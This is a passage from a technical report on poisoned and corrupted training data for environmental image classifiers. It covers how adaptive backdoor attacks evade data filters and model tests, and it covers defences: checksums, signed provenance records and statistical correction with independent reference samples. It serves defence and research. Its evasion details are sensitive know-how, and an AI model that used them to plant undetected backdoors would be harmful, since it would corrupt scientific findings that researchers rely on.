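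A researcher can avoid much of this by treating the filter's output as a list of images to inspect. An expert could check 200 tiles in an afternoon and restore the mangrove tiles. Checking 19,000 photographs would take much longer. The survey of image-scaling attacks also suggests that people who expect tampering will think they see it in clean pictures.

### Attackers who know about the filter

An attacker who knows how a filter works can design the poison to get past it. Lin and colleagues tried two such attacks on their own filter. One used a fainter trigger, which noise disturbs more easily, and poisoned 10% of the images to compensate. The filter found 99.7% of this poison when the classes were equal in size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others. The other attack added noise to a fifth of the poisoned images and kept their original labels, so the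 trigger no longer always went with the target label. Detection fell from 90% with equal classes to 60% with very unequal ones.

Filters that rely on activations have a similar weakness, because some attacks keep the activations of poisoned images close to those of clean ones. When class sizes were only mildly unequal, the spectral signatures filter found 12% and 16% of the poisoned images in two such attacks, compared with 56% for the simple trigger.

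In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Nearly three-quarters used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small pictures. A high detection rate in such a paper is weak evidence that the same filter would protect a large archive of photographs.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

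A user who has a pretrained model but not its training images can't filter the images, but can test the model. Neural Cleanse, one of the best-known tests, searches for the smallest pattern for each class that, when added to pictures of other things, makes the model assign them to that class. If the pattern for one class is much smaller than the rest, the model may have a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and two other model tests on ten poisoned models for each setting. The tests detected successful attacks that used a visible patch, but missed successful attacks by Narcissus, a method that leaves the labels correct. A search for small patterns might also miss a trigger spread over the whole image, like the wavelet patterns in the remote-sensing experiments. A natural shortcut, like the one for tennis balls in ImageNet, could make a test flag a model that nobody has attacked.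 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that whoever trains a model can plant certain backdoors that no practical test can find.

### Training that resists poison

Another approach is to leave the poisoned images in the collection and change the training so that the model doesn't learn from them. *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes, relies on networks often learning the link between a trigger and its label very quickly. The defender trains the network briefly, picks out the images on which its error is already lowest, and then trains it to unlearn them. Some clean images are also easy to learn. A land-cover model might learn open water and snow early, so the defender could pick out clean images of them by mistake.

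Abad and colleagues compared this method with other defences in about 2,800 completed runs on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. With *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged 80% when no images were poisoned, 64% when 1% were and 18% when 20% were. A user would notice an accuracy of 18%, but might accept 64% as the best possible on a difficult dataset.

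Some defences reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, average accuracy ranged from 82% with BadExpert to below 4% with another defence. But when 1% of the training set was poisoned, BadExpert left a backdoor working on 74% of triggered images, and spectral signatures left it working on 64%.

A defence's results on one collection did not reliably predict its results on another. A data-selection method called Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, where it cut attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, the same method reduced accuracy to about 13% even with no attack. Three other defences did not finish within ten hours in some tests. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so tuning might improve these results. However, an ecologist who doesn't know whether a collection is poisoned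 has no obvious way to do that tuning.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested how well fine-tuning removes a backdoor, using CIFAR-10 and 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower. They treated 76% of each collection as a poisoned public dataset and kept 19% as a private set of clean images. In the public set, they replaced a tenth of one class with pictures from other classes, each containing a trigger.

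The attack succeeded more than 60% of the time with several combinations of network and trigger. The networks' accuracy was almost the same on poisoned and clean validation images, so it did not reveal the backdoor. A few rounds of further training on the clean set removed most of the backdoor's effect without reducing accuracy, but NasNet still gave the attacker's chosen label to almost 20% of images with a black square.

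Later attacks are harder to remove. Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor in pretrained encoders, and it became active only after fine-tuning on clean images. Users therefore can't assume that fine-tuning has made a downloaded model safe.

Fine-tuning, the noise filter and newer detectors such as *SCR* (2026) all need some images that the user knows are clean. For a land-cover class, a team might label a few dozen tiles from scenes downloaded directly from ESA. For a rare species, a shared archive may hold most of the photographs that exist, so the team would have to decide which ones to trust before running the test.

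## Checksums, signatures and records of origin

A team that uses ESA's scenes as its known clean images first has to confirm that its files match the ones ESA released. Cryptographic checks can do this without anyone looking at the pictures, but they don't show whether the pictures and labels were originally correct.

### Four images and one change

A checksum is a short code that software computes from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character code. Changing one pixel gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The US Geological Survey, which distributes Landsat images, tells users in *Checksums Help* (2025) to compute the code for a downloaded file and compare it with the published one.

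Suppose a dataset contains four satellite tiles, and the operator of a mirror site replaces the tile showing a clearing with an older image of the same place under forest. A user who compares the files with the dataset maker's checksums will find that one doesn't match. But if the user got the checksums from the same mirror, its operator could have replaced those too.

A digital signature solves this problem. The maker signs the checksums with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The mirror's owner can publish new checksums but can't sign them as the maker. The user still needs to know that the public key belongs to the maker. A certificate from an organisation that both sides trust usually confirms this.

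A Merkle tree reduces all the checksums to a single one for the maker to sign. Software joins the checksums of two images and computes a checksum of the result. It then pairs the new checksums in the same way until only one, the root, remains. The checksums below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Code | Computed from | At release | In the user's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | Image file | 7c1e | 7c1e |
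| River | Image file | a04b | a04b |
| Clearing | Image file | 39d2 | e815 |
| Cropland | Image file | 5f60 | 5f60 |
| Pair A | Codes for forest and river | b2f7 | b2f7 |
| Pair B | Codes for clearing and cropland | 18ac | 904d |
| Root | Codes for pairs A and B | d63e | 27b9 |

The roots differ, so at least one image has changed. Pair A matches, so the forest and river images are unchanged. Pair B doesn't match, and checking its two images individually shows that the image of the clearing has changed.

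Comparing the checksums directly would be just as easy with only four images. For EuroSAT's 27,000 images, the tree would have 15 levels below the root, so a user could find one altered image by comparing at most 30 codes. The tree also lets someone check a single image without the rest of the dataset. To check the clearing image, the user needs only the codes for cropland and pair A to recompute the root. These codes can come from an untrusted mirror, because false ones would not produce the root that the maker signed.

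### A signed training set

The tree above would miss a changed label, because it covers only the image files. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, a preprint that appeared online in February 2026, proposes a design that includes the labels. Each example gets the code:

leaf = SHA-256(identifier, label, checksum of the original file, checksum of the processed file)

The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data, and stops if the root doesn't match the signed one. Each earlier stage, such as labelling or preprocessing, also signs its output. The maker can publish the root in a log that accepts additions but not deletions, which prevents anyone from changing the dataset's recorded history unnoticed. The signatures use ML-DSA-65, a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, because researchers may rely on a dataset's records for decades and a powerful enough quantum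 computer could forge most of the signatures now in use.

Dahme tested the attack on recordings of traffic at road junctions in Melbourne. Relabelling 48 trucks (0.5% of the dataset) as cars made a network classify 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, and overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

Errors in a rare habitat or antelope would be just as hard to see in an overall score, but the 95.7% success rate may not apply to images. Dahme used one small network and only about 182 training trucks, so the 48 false labels affected more than a quarter of them. The published figures are also inconsistent, because the strongest attack supposedly changed the labels of 192 trucks, more than the training set contained.

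The checksum defence doesn't depend on those figures. A checksum treats any file as a string of bytes, whether it holds a photograph, a radar scene or a sound recording, so Dahme is right to suggest that the design would work unchanged for thermal, radar and lidar data. Dahme showed that the program rejects an altered label file, but did not test it on an archive that people keep reprocessing.

The design is weaker against some of the attackers Dahme considers, including a malicious insider and a compromised labelling contractor. If the contractor falsifies the labels before signing them, the signature will be valid and training will go ahead. The record would at least show who supplied the labels.

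### Records for satellite archives

ESA's *EO data provenance with KSI blockchain* (2020) describes a prototype that used a blockchain to verify the integrity, time and origin of satellite products. The Copernicus portal now has a Traceability Service, specified in the Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem's *Traceability Service ICD* (2024).

The service stores a signed record, or trace, when a participating archive creates, copies or deletes a product or marks it as obsolete. Each trace includes a checksum, calculated by default with a fast method called BLAKE3. Anyone can check a file against the traces without an account. Traces can also include checksums for a product's parts, so a user who has kept only the red band of a Sentinel-2 scene can check that band.

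The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem also recommends that the trace of a processed or repackaged product identify its source products. If ESA found a calibration fault in a scene, users could then find the products made from it. A plain checksum can't help with a fault discovered after release.

Only authorised users can add traces, and the service does not track what people do with the products. A research group that cuts scenes into labelled tiles would need permission and a certificate to register the tiles. A genuine band can still pass the check after a user has lost the metadata that records the 2022 offset. The specification's sample signature uses RSA, which a quantum computer could break.

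USGS provides strong SHA-512 checksums for individual Landsat bands, but none for whole-scene bundles. For aerial photographs from the national NAIP programme, it provides only a 32-bit code, which is good at catching transfer errors, but an attacker could easily make an altered file with the same code. Users can get the checksums through scripts, but USGS has no plans to show them on its download websites.

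According to *Digital signature digest file*, from the commercial radar company Capella Space, each order includes a file of SHA-256 and MD5 checksums so that customers can detect tampering. The checksums come in the same bundle as the images, so someone who could replace the images could probably replace the checksums too. Customers might then miss the tampering unless they also had a copy of the checksums from elsewhere.

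### Dataset formats and loading software

Croissant is the MLCommons consortium's standard format for describing machine-learning datasets. Google Research's *Croissant* announced support for it from three large dataset hosts, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML. The current version, MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), makes a SHA-256 checksum optional for each file, though "strongly recommended" for datasets with numbered versions. MLCommons advises against checksums for files that are still being updated.

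A single file listed in Croissant metadata may be an archive of thousands of pictures, so a failed check can show that the archive has changed without showing which pictures are affected. Some examples in the Croissant specification also have invalid checksums. Several have codes of 32 or 40 characters in the SHA-256 field, where there should be 64, and one has only the word "sha256".

A published checksum is useful only if someone compares it with the file, and most people leave that to the software that loads the data. Sanz (2026), in *TorchGeo and IBM TerraTorch Join Forces*, calls TorchGeo one of the most influential and widely used open-source libraries for AI on geographic data. TorchGeo stores an MD5 checksum for EuroSAT but doesn't use it unless the user turns on checking, which "may be slow", according to the documentation. Even then, TorchGeo checks only the files it downloads itself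 and accepts an archive or image folder already on the disk without checking it.

Libraries differ in what they check by default. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.eurosat* shows that torchvision, a general image library, always checks the colour version of EuroSAT when downloading it, but accepts an existing folder without checking it. A student who copies a EuroSAT folder from a shared laboratory drive would therefore get no integrity check from either TorchGeo or torchvision. Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* lists SHA-256 checks as "disabled by default", although its loader does check the list of files and the number of samples.

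People can create two different files with the same MD5 checksum. A dishonest dataset maker could therefore prepare a clean version and a poisoned version of an archive that share a checksum. An outsider still has no practical way to make a different file that matches the checksum of an existing archive.

TorchGeo's download address for EuroSAT points to one fixed version on Hugging Face, so later edits to the collection shouldn't reach TorchGeo users. TorchGeo also asks anyone who wants it to rehost a dataset to document where the data came from and what they changed. The software package has stronger protection than the data. For version 0.9.0, the TorchGeo download page provides checksums and a signed record, in a public log, of the code used and how the package was built.

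### Credentials for photographs

Content credentials, based on a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a signed history to a picture. A camera that supports them can sign a photograph at capture, and editing software can add a record of each change. If the bird photograph from Brazil had carried credentials, and the AI tool had added to them, reviewers could have seen that someone had edited it, but they would still have needed to recognise the oriole.

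The signature also covers whatever the camera produces, including its mistakes. If a phone's automatic processing added false stripes to a lizard before the phone signed the picture, the picture would still have valid credentials. So would a photograph of a printed picture of a rare animal. In both cases the metadata and the record of later edits could be accurate.

Most existing wildlife photographs have no credentials, so a platform can't treat missing credentials as a sign of tampering. Platforms would also have to preserve the signed record when they resize uploads, and pass it on to the people who download training sets.

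### Advice from cyber agencies

Dataset makers should publish a checksum for every raw item, and users should check each item against its checksum when they download it and discard any that fail. Both should use quantum-resistant signatures and keep a change log that nobody can rewrite. Anyone who permanently stores a resized or cropped image should save it as a new entry and document the change. The US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommend most of these measures in *AI Data Security* (2025).

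The guidance is mainly for organisations such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, and some of it would be hard for a volunteer project to follow. For example, the NSA wants dataset makers to certify, as far as they can, that a release contains no malicious or inaccurate material. No one could honestly certify that ImageNet has no inaccurate labels, and citizen-science collections depend on correcting records after publication.

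The agencies also suggest that gradual changes in a model's performance more likely come from drift, meaning ordinary changes in its input data, and abrupt changes from an attack. The Sentinel-2 offset is a counterexample, because it changed the stored values overnight without an attack. The guidance's own examples of causes of drift include a switch from miles to kilometres, which would also be abrupt.

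The agencies accept that the metadata in content credentials can't alone show whether a picture is true. They also warn that subtle edits, which look valid to a human reviewer but affect a model, are harder to defend against.

### Faults that pass the check

A signed checksum can reveal corruption only if it enters after the maker signs.

| How corruption enters | Would the maker's signed checksum reveal it? |
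|---|---|
| A mirror site replaces an image | Yes |
| A lapsed web address serves a new picture | Yes, if the maker recorded a checksum for the original |
| Someone changes labels after release | Yes, if the checksum covers the labels |
| Someone alters files on the user's computer after the first check | Only if the software checks again |
| An annotator mislabels images before release | No |
| A contributor uploads a retouched photograph or one with a hidden trigger | No |
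| A user ignores the Sentinel-2 offset | No, because the file is genuine |
| The reference data contain the same mistake as the training labels | No |

The best-documented faults in real collections are in the "No" rows. The oriole photograph already showed a different species when it reached iNaturalist, ImageNet's wrong labels were part of the official release, and ESA's files were correct. Signed checksums mainly protect against tampering that researchers have shown to be possible but that nobody has confirmed in an environmental image collection. Two teams that downloaded the same collection a year apart can also compare checksums to see whether they trained on the same labels.

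### Reprocessing and its costs

Satellite researchers routinely have good reasons to crop scenes, move them onto another map grid and compress them, and each step changes the file's checksum. Even saving an image in a different lossless format changes the checksum, although the pixel values stay the same. A failed check therefore doesn't show whether someone erased a forest clearing from the image or only compressed the file.

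More tolerant checks are less secure. A checksum computed from the pixel values instead of the file tolerates a change of format but not reprojection. Perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture looks similar, tolerate more kinds of change. However, adversarial perturbations also leave a picture looking similar, so a check loose enough to accept heavy JPEG compression would probably accept many attacks.

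A user can avoid this problem by downloading the original scenes, checking them and repeating the processing. This requires the dataset's creator to have published the code and settings. Only 8 of the 26 environmental papers in the Gothenburg study published them. Different versions of the same software may round pixel values differently, so even a correct repeat may not match the dataset exactly.

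The alternative is a chain of signed records, in which each person who changes a file signs the new version and names the old one. Copernicus traces can work this way. The chain breaks wherever somebody doesn't keep a record, and a signature identifies who described the processing but doesn't prove that the description is true. A repackager could claim only to have cropped a scene when they had also altered it, and someone would have to repeat the crop to find out.

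Computing checksums takes little time. The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem delivered just over 200 petabytes in 2024, or about 690 gigabytes per registered user. At an assumed speed of one gigabyte a second, each user could check that much data in less than 12 minutes a year. The full 13-band EuroSAT collection holds about 2.9 gigabytes of pixel values, so TorchGeo could check it in a few seconds. Saving time is a poor reason to leave the check off for a dataset of that size, though it matters more for collections of many terabytes.

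Most of the cost would come from storing old versions and maintaining records and signatures, and it would fall unevenly. Providers would need to keep old versions because a checksum can't restore a deleted scene. Keeping both versions after reprocessing an entire 80-petabyte archive could double the storage needed. Repackagers would have to record their inputs and sign again after every revision, and many are research teams with no budget for maintaining a dataset after publication. Hosts that convert pixel values on request would have to sign results that don't exist as files until a user requests them.

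Users would spend time on false alarms. Hugging Face tells them that a failed check probably means the author changed the files, and explains how to turn the checks off. If most alarms are false, people will get used to ignoring them. But automatically discarding every file that fails, as the cyber agencies advise, could remove valid data from environmental research. If a provider had reprocessed only the scenes from one dry year, a user with the old checksums would discard that whole year, and the trend might no longer show the drought.

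## Checking a finding against independent reference data

A signed file can still contain a wrong label, and no practical test can rule out every backdoor. A researcher can work around both problems by measuring a model's errors on a sample of places or photographs whose correct labels were established independently. The researcher can then use those measurements to correct an estimate of an area or a policy's effect, although the sample won't show what caused the errors.

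### Estimating area from a random sample

The usual method for maps is design-based area estimation, which *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) recommends for studies of land change. The researcher draws points at random within each map class, and trained interpreters decide what is actually at each point. The method is called "design-based" because it relies on how the researcher drew the sample and requires no assumptions about the model that made the map.

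Every place must have some chance of being drawn, and the researcher must know that chance for each selected point. Points chosen because they were easy to reach don't meet these conditions. If cloud hides a point in all the reference images, its chance of selection is effectively zero, so Olofsson and colleagues ask researchers to report how often this happens.

The estimate weights each class by its mapped area:

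estimated loss = Σ (mapped area of class × share of its points with true loss)

In the hypothetical region from earlier, the corrupted model missed 40% of the clearings and mapped 139.6 km² of forest loss where the truth was 200 km². A typical sample would give these results:

| Map class | Mapped area | Points | Points with true loss | Estimated true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 139.6 km² | 100 | 86.0% | 120 km² |
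| Stable | 9,860.4 km² | 1,000 | 0.811% | 80 km² |
| Total | 10,000 km² | 1,100 | – | 200 km² |

The estimate returns to the true figure because some points in the stable class fall on clearings that the map missed. The map is now used only to divide up the land, so a worse map makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another:

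standard error = √ Σ [A² × p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)]

For each class, A is the mapped area, p is the share of points with true loss and n is the number of points. Here the standard error is about 28 km², which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 144 to 256 km². This interval barely excludes the corrupted figure of 139.6 km².

The published version of the guidance, Olofsson and colleagues (2014), gives a hypothetical example of a similar problem. A map shows 18,000 hectares of deforestation, and a sample of 640 points gives an estimate of 21,158 hectares, plus or minus 6,158. The interval includes the mapped figure, so the sample doesn't show that the map's total is wrong. A quarter of the estimated area comes from just three points, which the map classified as stable but interpreters identified as deforested.

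Independent samples can also expose bias in maps that nobody has deliberately corrupted. *Debiasing Estimates of Global Forest Cover Loss* (Gordon, Stone and colleagues, 2026) used interpreters' readings of high-resolution images of sampled places in Africa to show that widely used satellite measures underestimated deforestation where it was highest. A comparison based on those measures would understate the difference between the worst-affected areas and the rest.

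### The cost of detecting moderate corruption

The corrupted map in the example understates forest loss by 30%, yet 1,100 interpreted points are barely enough to detect the error. The stable sample should contain about eight missed clearings. If it contains seven or fewer, the interval will usually include 139.6 km², so a team drawing a sample of this size would detect the error only a little more than half the time.

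Smaller faults take much more work to detect. If recall had fallen to 0.80, the map would show 179.6 km² of loss, about 10% too little. A typical sample would need about 5,100 points in the stable class to rule out that figure. Assuming five minutes per point, checking these and the 100 points in the loss class would take more than 430 hours, up from about 90.

How the points are divided between classes also matters. *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (2012) warns that concentrating points in the mapped-change class may not be a good way to estimate the area of change, although it helps to measure the map's precision. In the forest example, the stable class accounts for 97% of the variance (the square of the standard error), so splitting the 1,100 points equally between the two classes would raise the standard error from 28 to 38 km².

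A team can get a more precise estimate if it can guess where the map misses clearings. Suppose 70 of the 80 km² of missed loss lies in a 500 km² strip along roads. If the team made that strip a separate class and put half of the 1,000 stable points there, the standard error would fall to about 16 km².

Policy comparisons are harder because each side needs its own sample. In the earlier example, corruption inside protected areas made protection appear to reduce forest loss by 0.6 percentage points when it had no effect. With 1,100 sample points inside the protected areas and 1,100 outside, split between map classes as before, the estimated effect would be zero, plus or minus about 0.63 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rule out the false effect. The protected areas cover only a tenth of the region, but they need about as many sample points as the whole region did for the same relative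 precision, because precision depends on how many missed clearings the sample contains.

### Many predictions and a few trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference applies the same kind of correction to averages, percentiles and regression effects. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for studies with many model outputs and few trusted measurements. One version, which works for all these quantities, is:

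corrected estimate = estimate from all predictions + (estimate from trusted labels − estimate from predictions at the same places)

The part in brackets measures how much the predictions distort the result. In the protected-area example, the full map gives an effect of −0.6 percentage points. If the trusted labels show no effect at the sampled points and the map's predictions for those points show −0.6, the correction is +0.6 and the final estimate is zero.

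In a real sample, chance affects both figures in the brackets. If the predictions are good, it shifts both in much the same way, so their difference is precise. Corrupted predictions follow the truth less closely, which widens the confidence interval but still protects the user from the false result.

Wang and Kluger, in *Prediction-Powered Inference for Agricultural Decision-Making*, explain that the guarantee holds whatever the map's quality, even if its errors are correlated with other variables in the analysis. The method does have some requirements:

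- The labelled places must be a random sample of the population under study.
- The model must not have learned from those labels.
- The labels must be right.

Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, studied where deforestation happened in the Brazilian Amazon between 2000 and 2015, using 963,548 pixels from a NASA forest map and 1,386 randomly sampled reference points. From the map alone, they estimated that deforestation was more likely near rivers, with a very narrow confidence interval. After they corrected the map with the reference points, the interval included zero, so there may be no such link.

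Adding the map gave little extra precision in that case. The corrected interval for rivers was as narrow as one calculated without the map from 1.2 times as many reference points. In a study of US house prices, the same multiple for household income was 16.7.

Lu and colleagues also distorted data on US forest cover and population to see when the method would fail. In one test, a distorted population map still had an R² of 0.92, meaning it accounted for 92% of the variation in the true values. Using it without correction nearly doubled the estimated link between population and forest cover. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true values in nearly all the tests, as they should.

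In a newer application, *Scalable vision guided crop yield estimation* (2026) combines a model's yield estimates from photographs of fields with crop cuts, in which people harvest part of a field and measure the yield.

Studies of change over time need extra care, because trusted labels often cover only recent years. Rizvi, Burt and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-powered inference for time series across space*, note that the standard intervals treat observations as independent, although those from nearby dates are often similar. Their version accounts for this similarity, but it assumes that the average being measured stays constant over time, and they have not yet fully proved that its intervals are valid. A change in processing, such as the 2022 Sentinel-2 offset, could also cause a problem. If all the labels dated from after the offset, a correction based on them could add an error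 to estimates for earlier years.

Correcting a total doesn't necessarily correct a comparison. Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, shows that if researchers know each place's chance of being selected for labeling, they can weight the labels to remove the bias, however the errors cluster on the map. If they don't know those chances and adjust only for the overall average, the estimated effect of a variable such as elevation can still be wrong.

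### Occupancy models that allow for false detections

Ecologists can build a similar correction into an occupancy model. Unlike the basic version, a false-positive occupancy model allows for records of a species at sites where it is absent:

chance of a record on one occasion = ψ × p₁₁ + (1 − ψ) × p₁₀

ψ is again the share of occupied sites, p₁₁ is the chance of a record at an occupied site, and p₁₀ is the chance of a false record at an empty one. Suppose these are 40%, 50% and 5%, and the survey has five occasions. About 52% of the sites will then have at least one record, well above the true 40%. But occupied sites will average 2.5 records and empty ones 0.25, and the model uses this difference to tell them apart. It would give a site with one record a 34% chance of being occupied, and a site with three records a chance of more than 99%.

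The records alone can't show which group of sites is occupied. A species that occupied 60% of sites but was rarely recorded there, and was often falsely recorded elsewhere, would fit the data equally well. Researchers therefore assume that true detections are more likely than false ones, or add some records that people have checked.

*A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* (Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods on sound recordings of howler monkeys in Belize. The best estimate, made after extensive human checking, was that the monkeys were present at 32 of 58 sites (55%).

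| Method | Recordings that people checked | Estimated occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Ten high-scoring clips per site | 57% |
| Standard model | Ten random clips per site | 26% |
| Simple false-positive model | None | 56% |
| False-positive model using classifier scores (Rhinehart version) | None | 72% |
| The same model | Ten high-scoring clips per site | 53% |
| False-positive model using classifier scores (Kéry version) | None | 91% |

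The simple false-positive model did well with a sensible cut-off for the classifier's scores, but with a very low cut-off its estimate was off by as much as 45 percentage points. Katsis and colleagues concluded that, for an easily detected species and a good classifier, it was more practical to check the highest-scoring clips and use the standard model.

All the false-positive models in that study assumed the same rate of false records at every site, but look-alike species make the rate vary between sites. In the Kenyan camera-trap experiment, false records of Grant's gazelle would have been most common where Thomson's gazelle lived, so using a model with one overall error rate could still make that pattern look like a real response to people. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by adding three false records, rather than one, at each chosen site.

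In *A classification-occupancy model based on automatically identified species data*, Ogawa, Gosselin and colleagues (2025) modelled five farmland birds in Germany using only a classifier's detections and scores. They assumed that the scores reflected only how reliable a detection was, and warn that species with similar calls can violate this assumption. Their model did well in simulations, but when they compared it with separate surveys by people, it was no better than simpler models at distinguishing occupied sites from empty ones.

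*Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that repeatedly selects records for an expert to check, favouring those likely to reduce uncertainty about occupancy the most. On camera-trap and sound data, the method produced conclusions close to those from fully labelled data, with far fewer checks than untargeted review. The camera-trap test covered only the 25 most common species, so it provides little evidence of how well the method works for the rare species that classifiers handle worst.

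Labels from targeted checks are also a poor substitute for a random sample. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) warns that when people label mainly the pictures that confuse a model, difficult cases become too common in the archive. It recommends that archives record how they chose pictures for labelling. Without that record, a later team might use the labels as reference data and misjudge its own model.

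### Agreement between sensors and datasets

Another defence is to repeat the analysis with a different sensor or dataset. Suppose two maps each miss 40% of the clearings. If their errors are independent, the maps will disagree about 48% of the clearings, which is hard to overlook. If the models that produced the maps learned from the same wrong labels, they may miss exactly the same clearings, so the maps would agree everywhere.

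The value of agreement therefore depends on what the two maps have in common:

| Second map | What it shares with the first | Fault that agreement could hide |
|---|---|---|
| A different network trained on the same dataset | Images and labels | Poisoning or systematic labelling mistakes |
| Another team's map from the same satellite archive | Image files | A missed processing change |
| A radar map with labels made from optical images | Labels | Mistakes in the optical labels |
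| A radar map with separately collected field labels | Perhaps only a definition of forest | A misleading definition |

Maps made with a different sensor can still depend on labels derived from the original sensor's images. In Kothari and colleagues' river study, for example, the labels came from Sentinel-2 images, so an error in those images could have entered the radar maps too. Two models built on the same pretrained encoder could likewise inherit the same backdoor, even if separate teams fine-tuned them.

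Disagreement between maps is useful but doesn't show which map is wrong. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which people labelling high-resolution images found 40% to 47% more dryland forest than earlier satellite maps had shown. They also cite a comparison of three global land-cover maps in which one showed more shrubland than the others and another showed more grassland. Different definitions may explain part of these differences. Checking a random sample of the places where two maps disagree can show which is right more often, but not the mistakes they share.

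### Faulty reference labels and distant samples

All these corrections depend on the reference labels, and a few wrong labels can greatly distort the result. In the forest example, each point in the stable class represents almost 10 km². Someone who wanted to hide the map's corruption could relabel six of the eight missed clearings as stable, which would reduce the estimate from 200 to about 140 km².

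Reference labels can also come from the same source as the map. Olofsson and colleagues accept using the same Landsat images for both, provided that the labelling process is more accurate than the mapping process. Careful interpreters can correct a model's mistakes this way, but they can't see a clearing that someone has erased from the image. Even data called "ground truth" may come from images. The Amazon reference points in Lu and colleagues' study, for example, came from Landsat and Google Earth.

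Publishing the locations of the 1,100 points too early would also let an attacker leave the images of those points alone and alter the rest. The sample would then show the error rates of the sound model, and the "corrected" estimate would be about 146 km². A team can prevent this by finishing the map before it draws the points. It can also ask several interpreters to label the points separately, using images from more than one provider.

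Sample size is again a problem for rare classes. *Sampling strategies for estimating accuracy and area* notes that specific types of land-cover change may be extremely rare. Suppose a habitat covers 10 km² of the 10,000 km² region and the map misses 4 km² of it. A random sample of 1,000 points from the rest of the region would contain none of the missed habitat about two times in three. The formula would then give that class a standard error of zero, producing a narrow confidence interval that is wrong.

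A sample from one region may also be a poor guide to map errors in another. In the protected-area example, the land outside the protected areas had normal error rates. If a team applied those rates inside them, it would estimate 14.6 km² of forest loss, which is close to the corrupted map's 14.0 km² and well below the true loss of 20 km².
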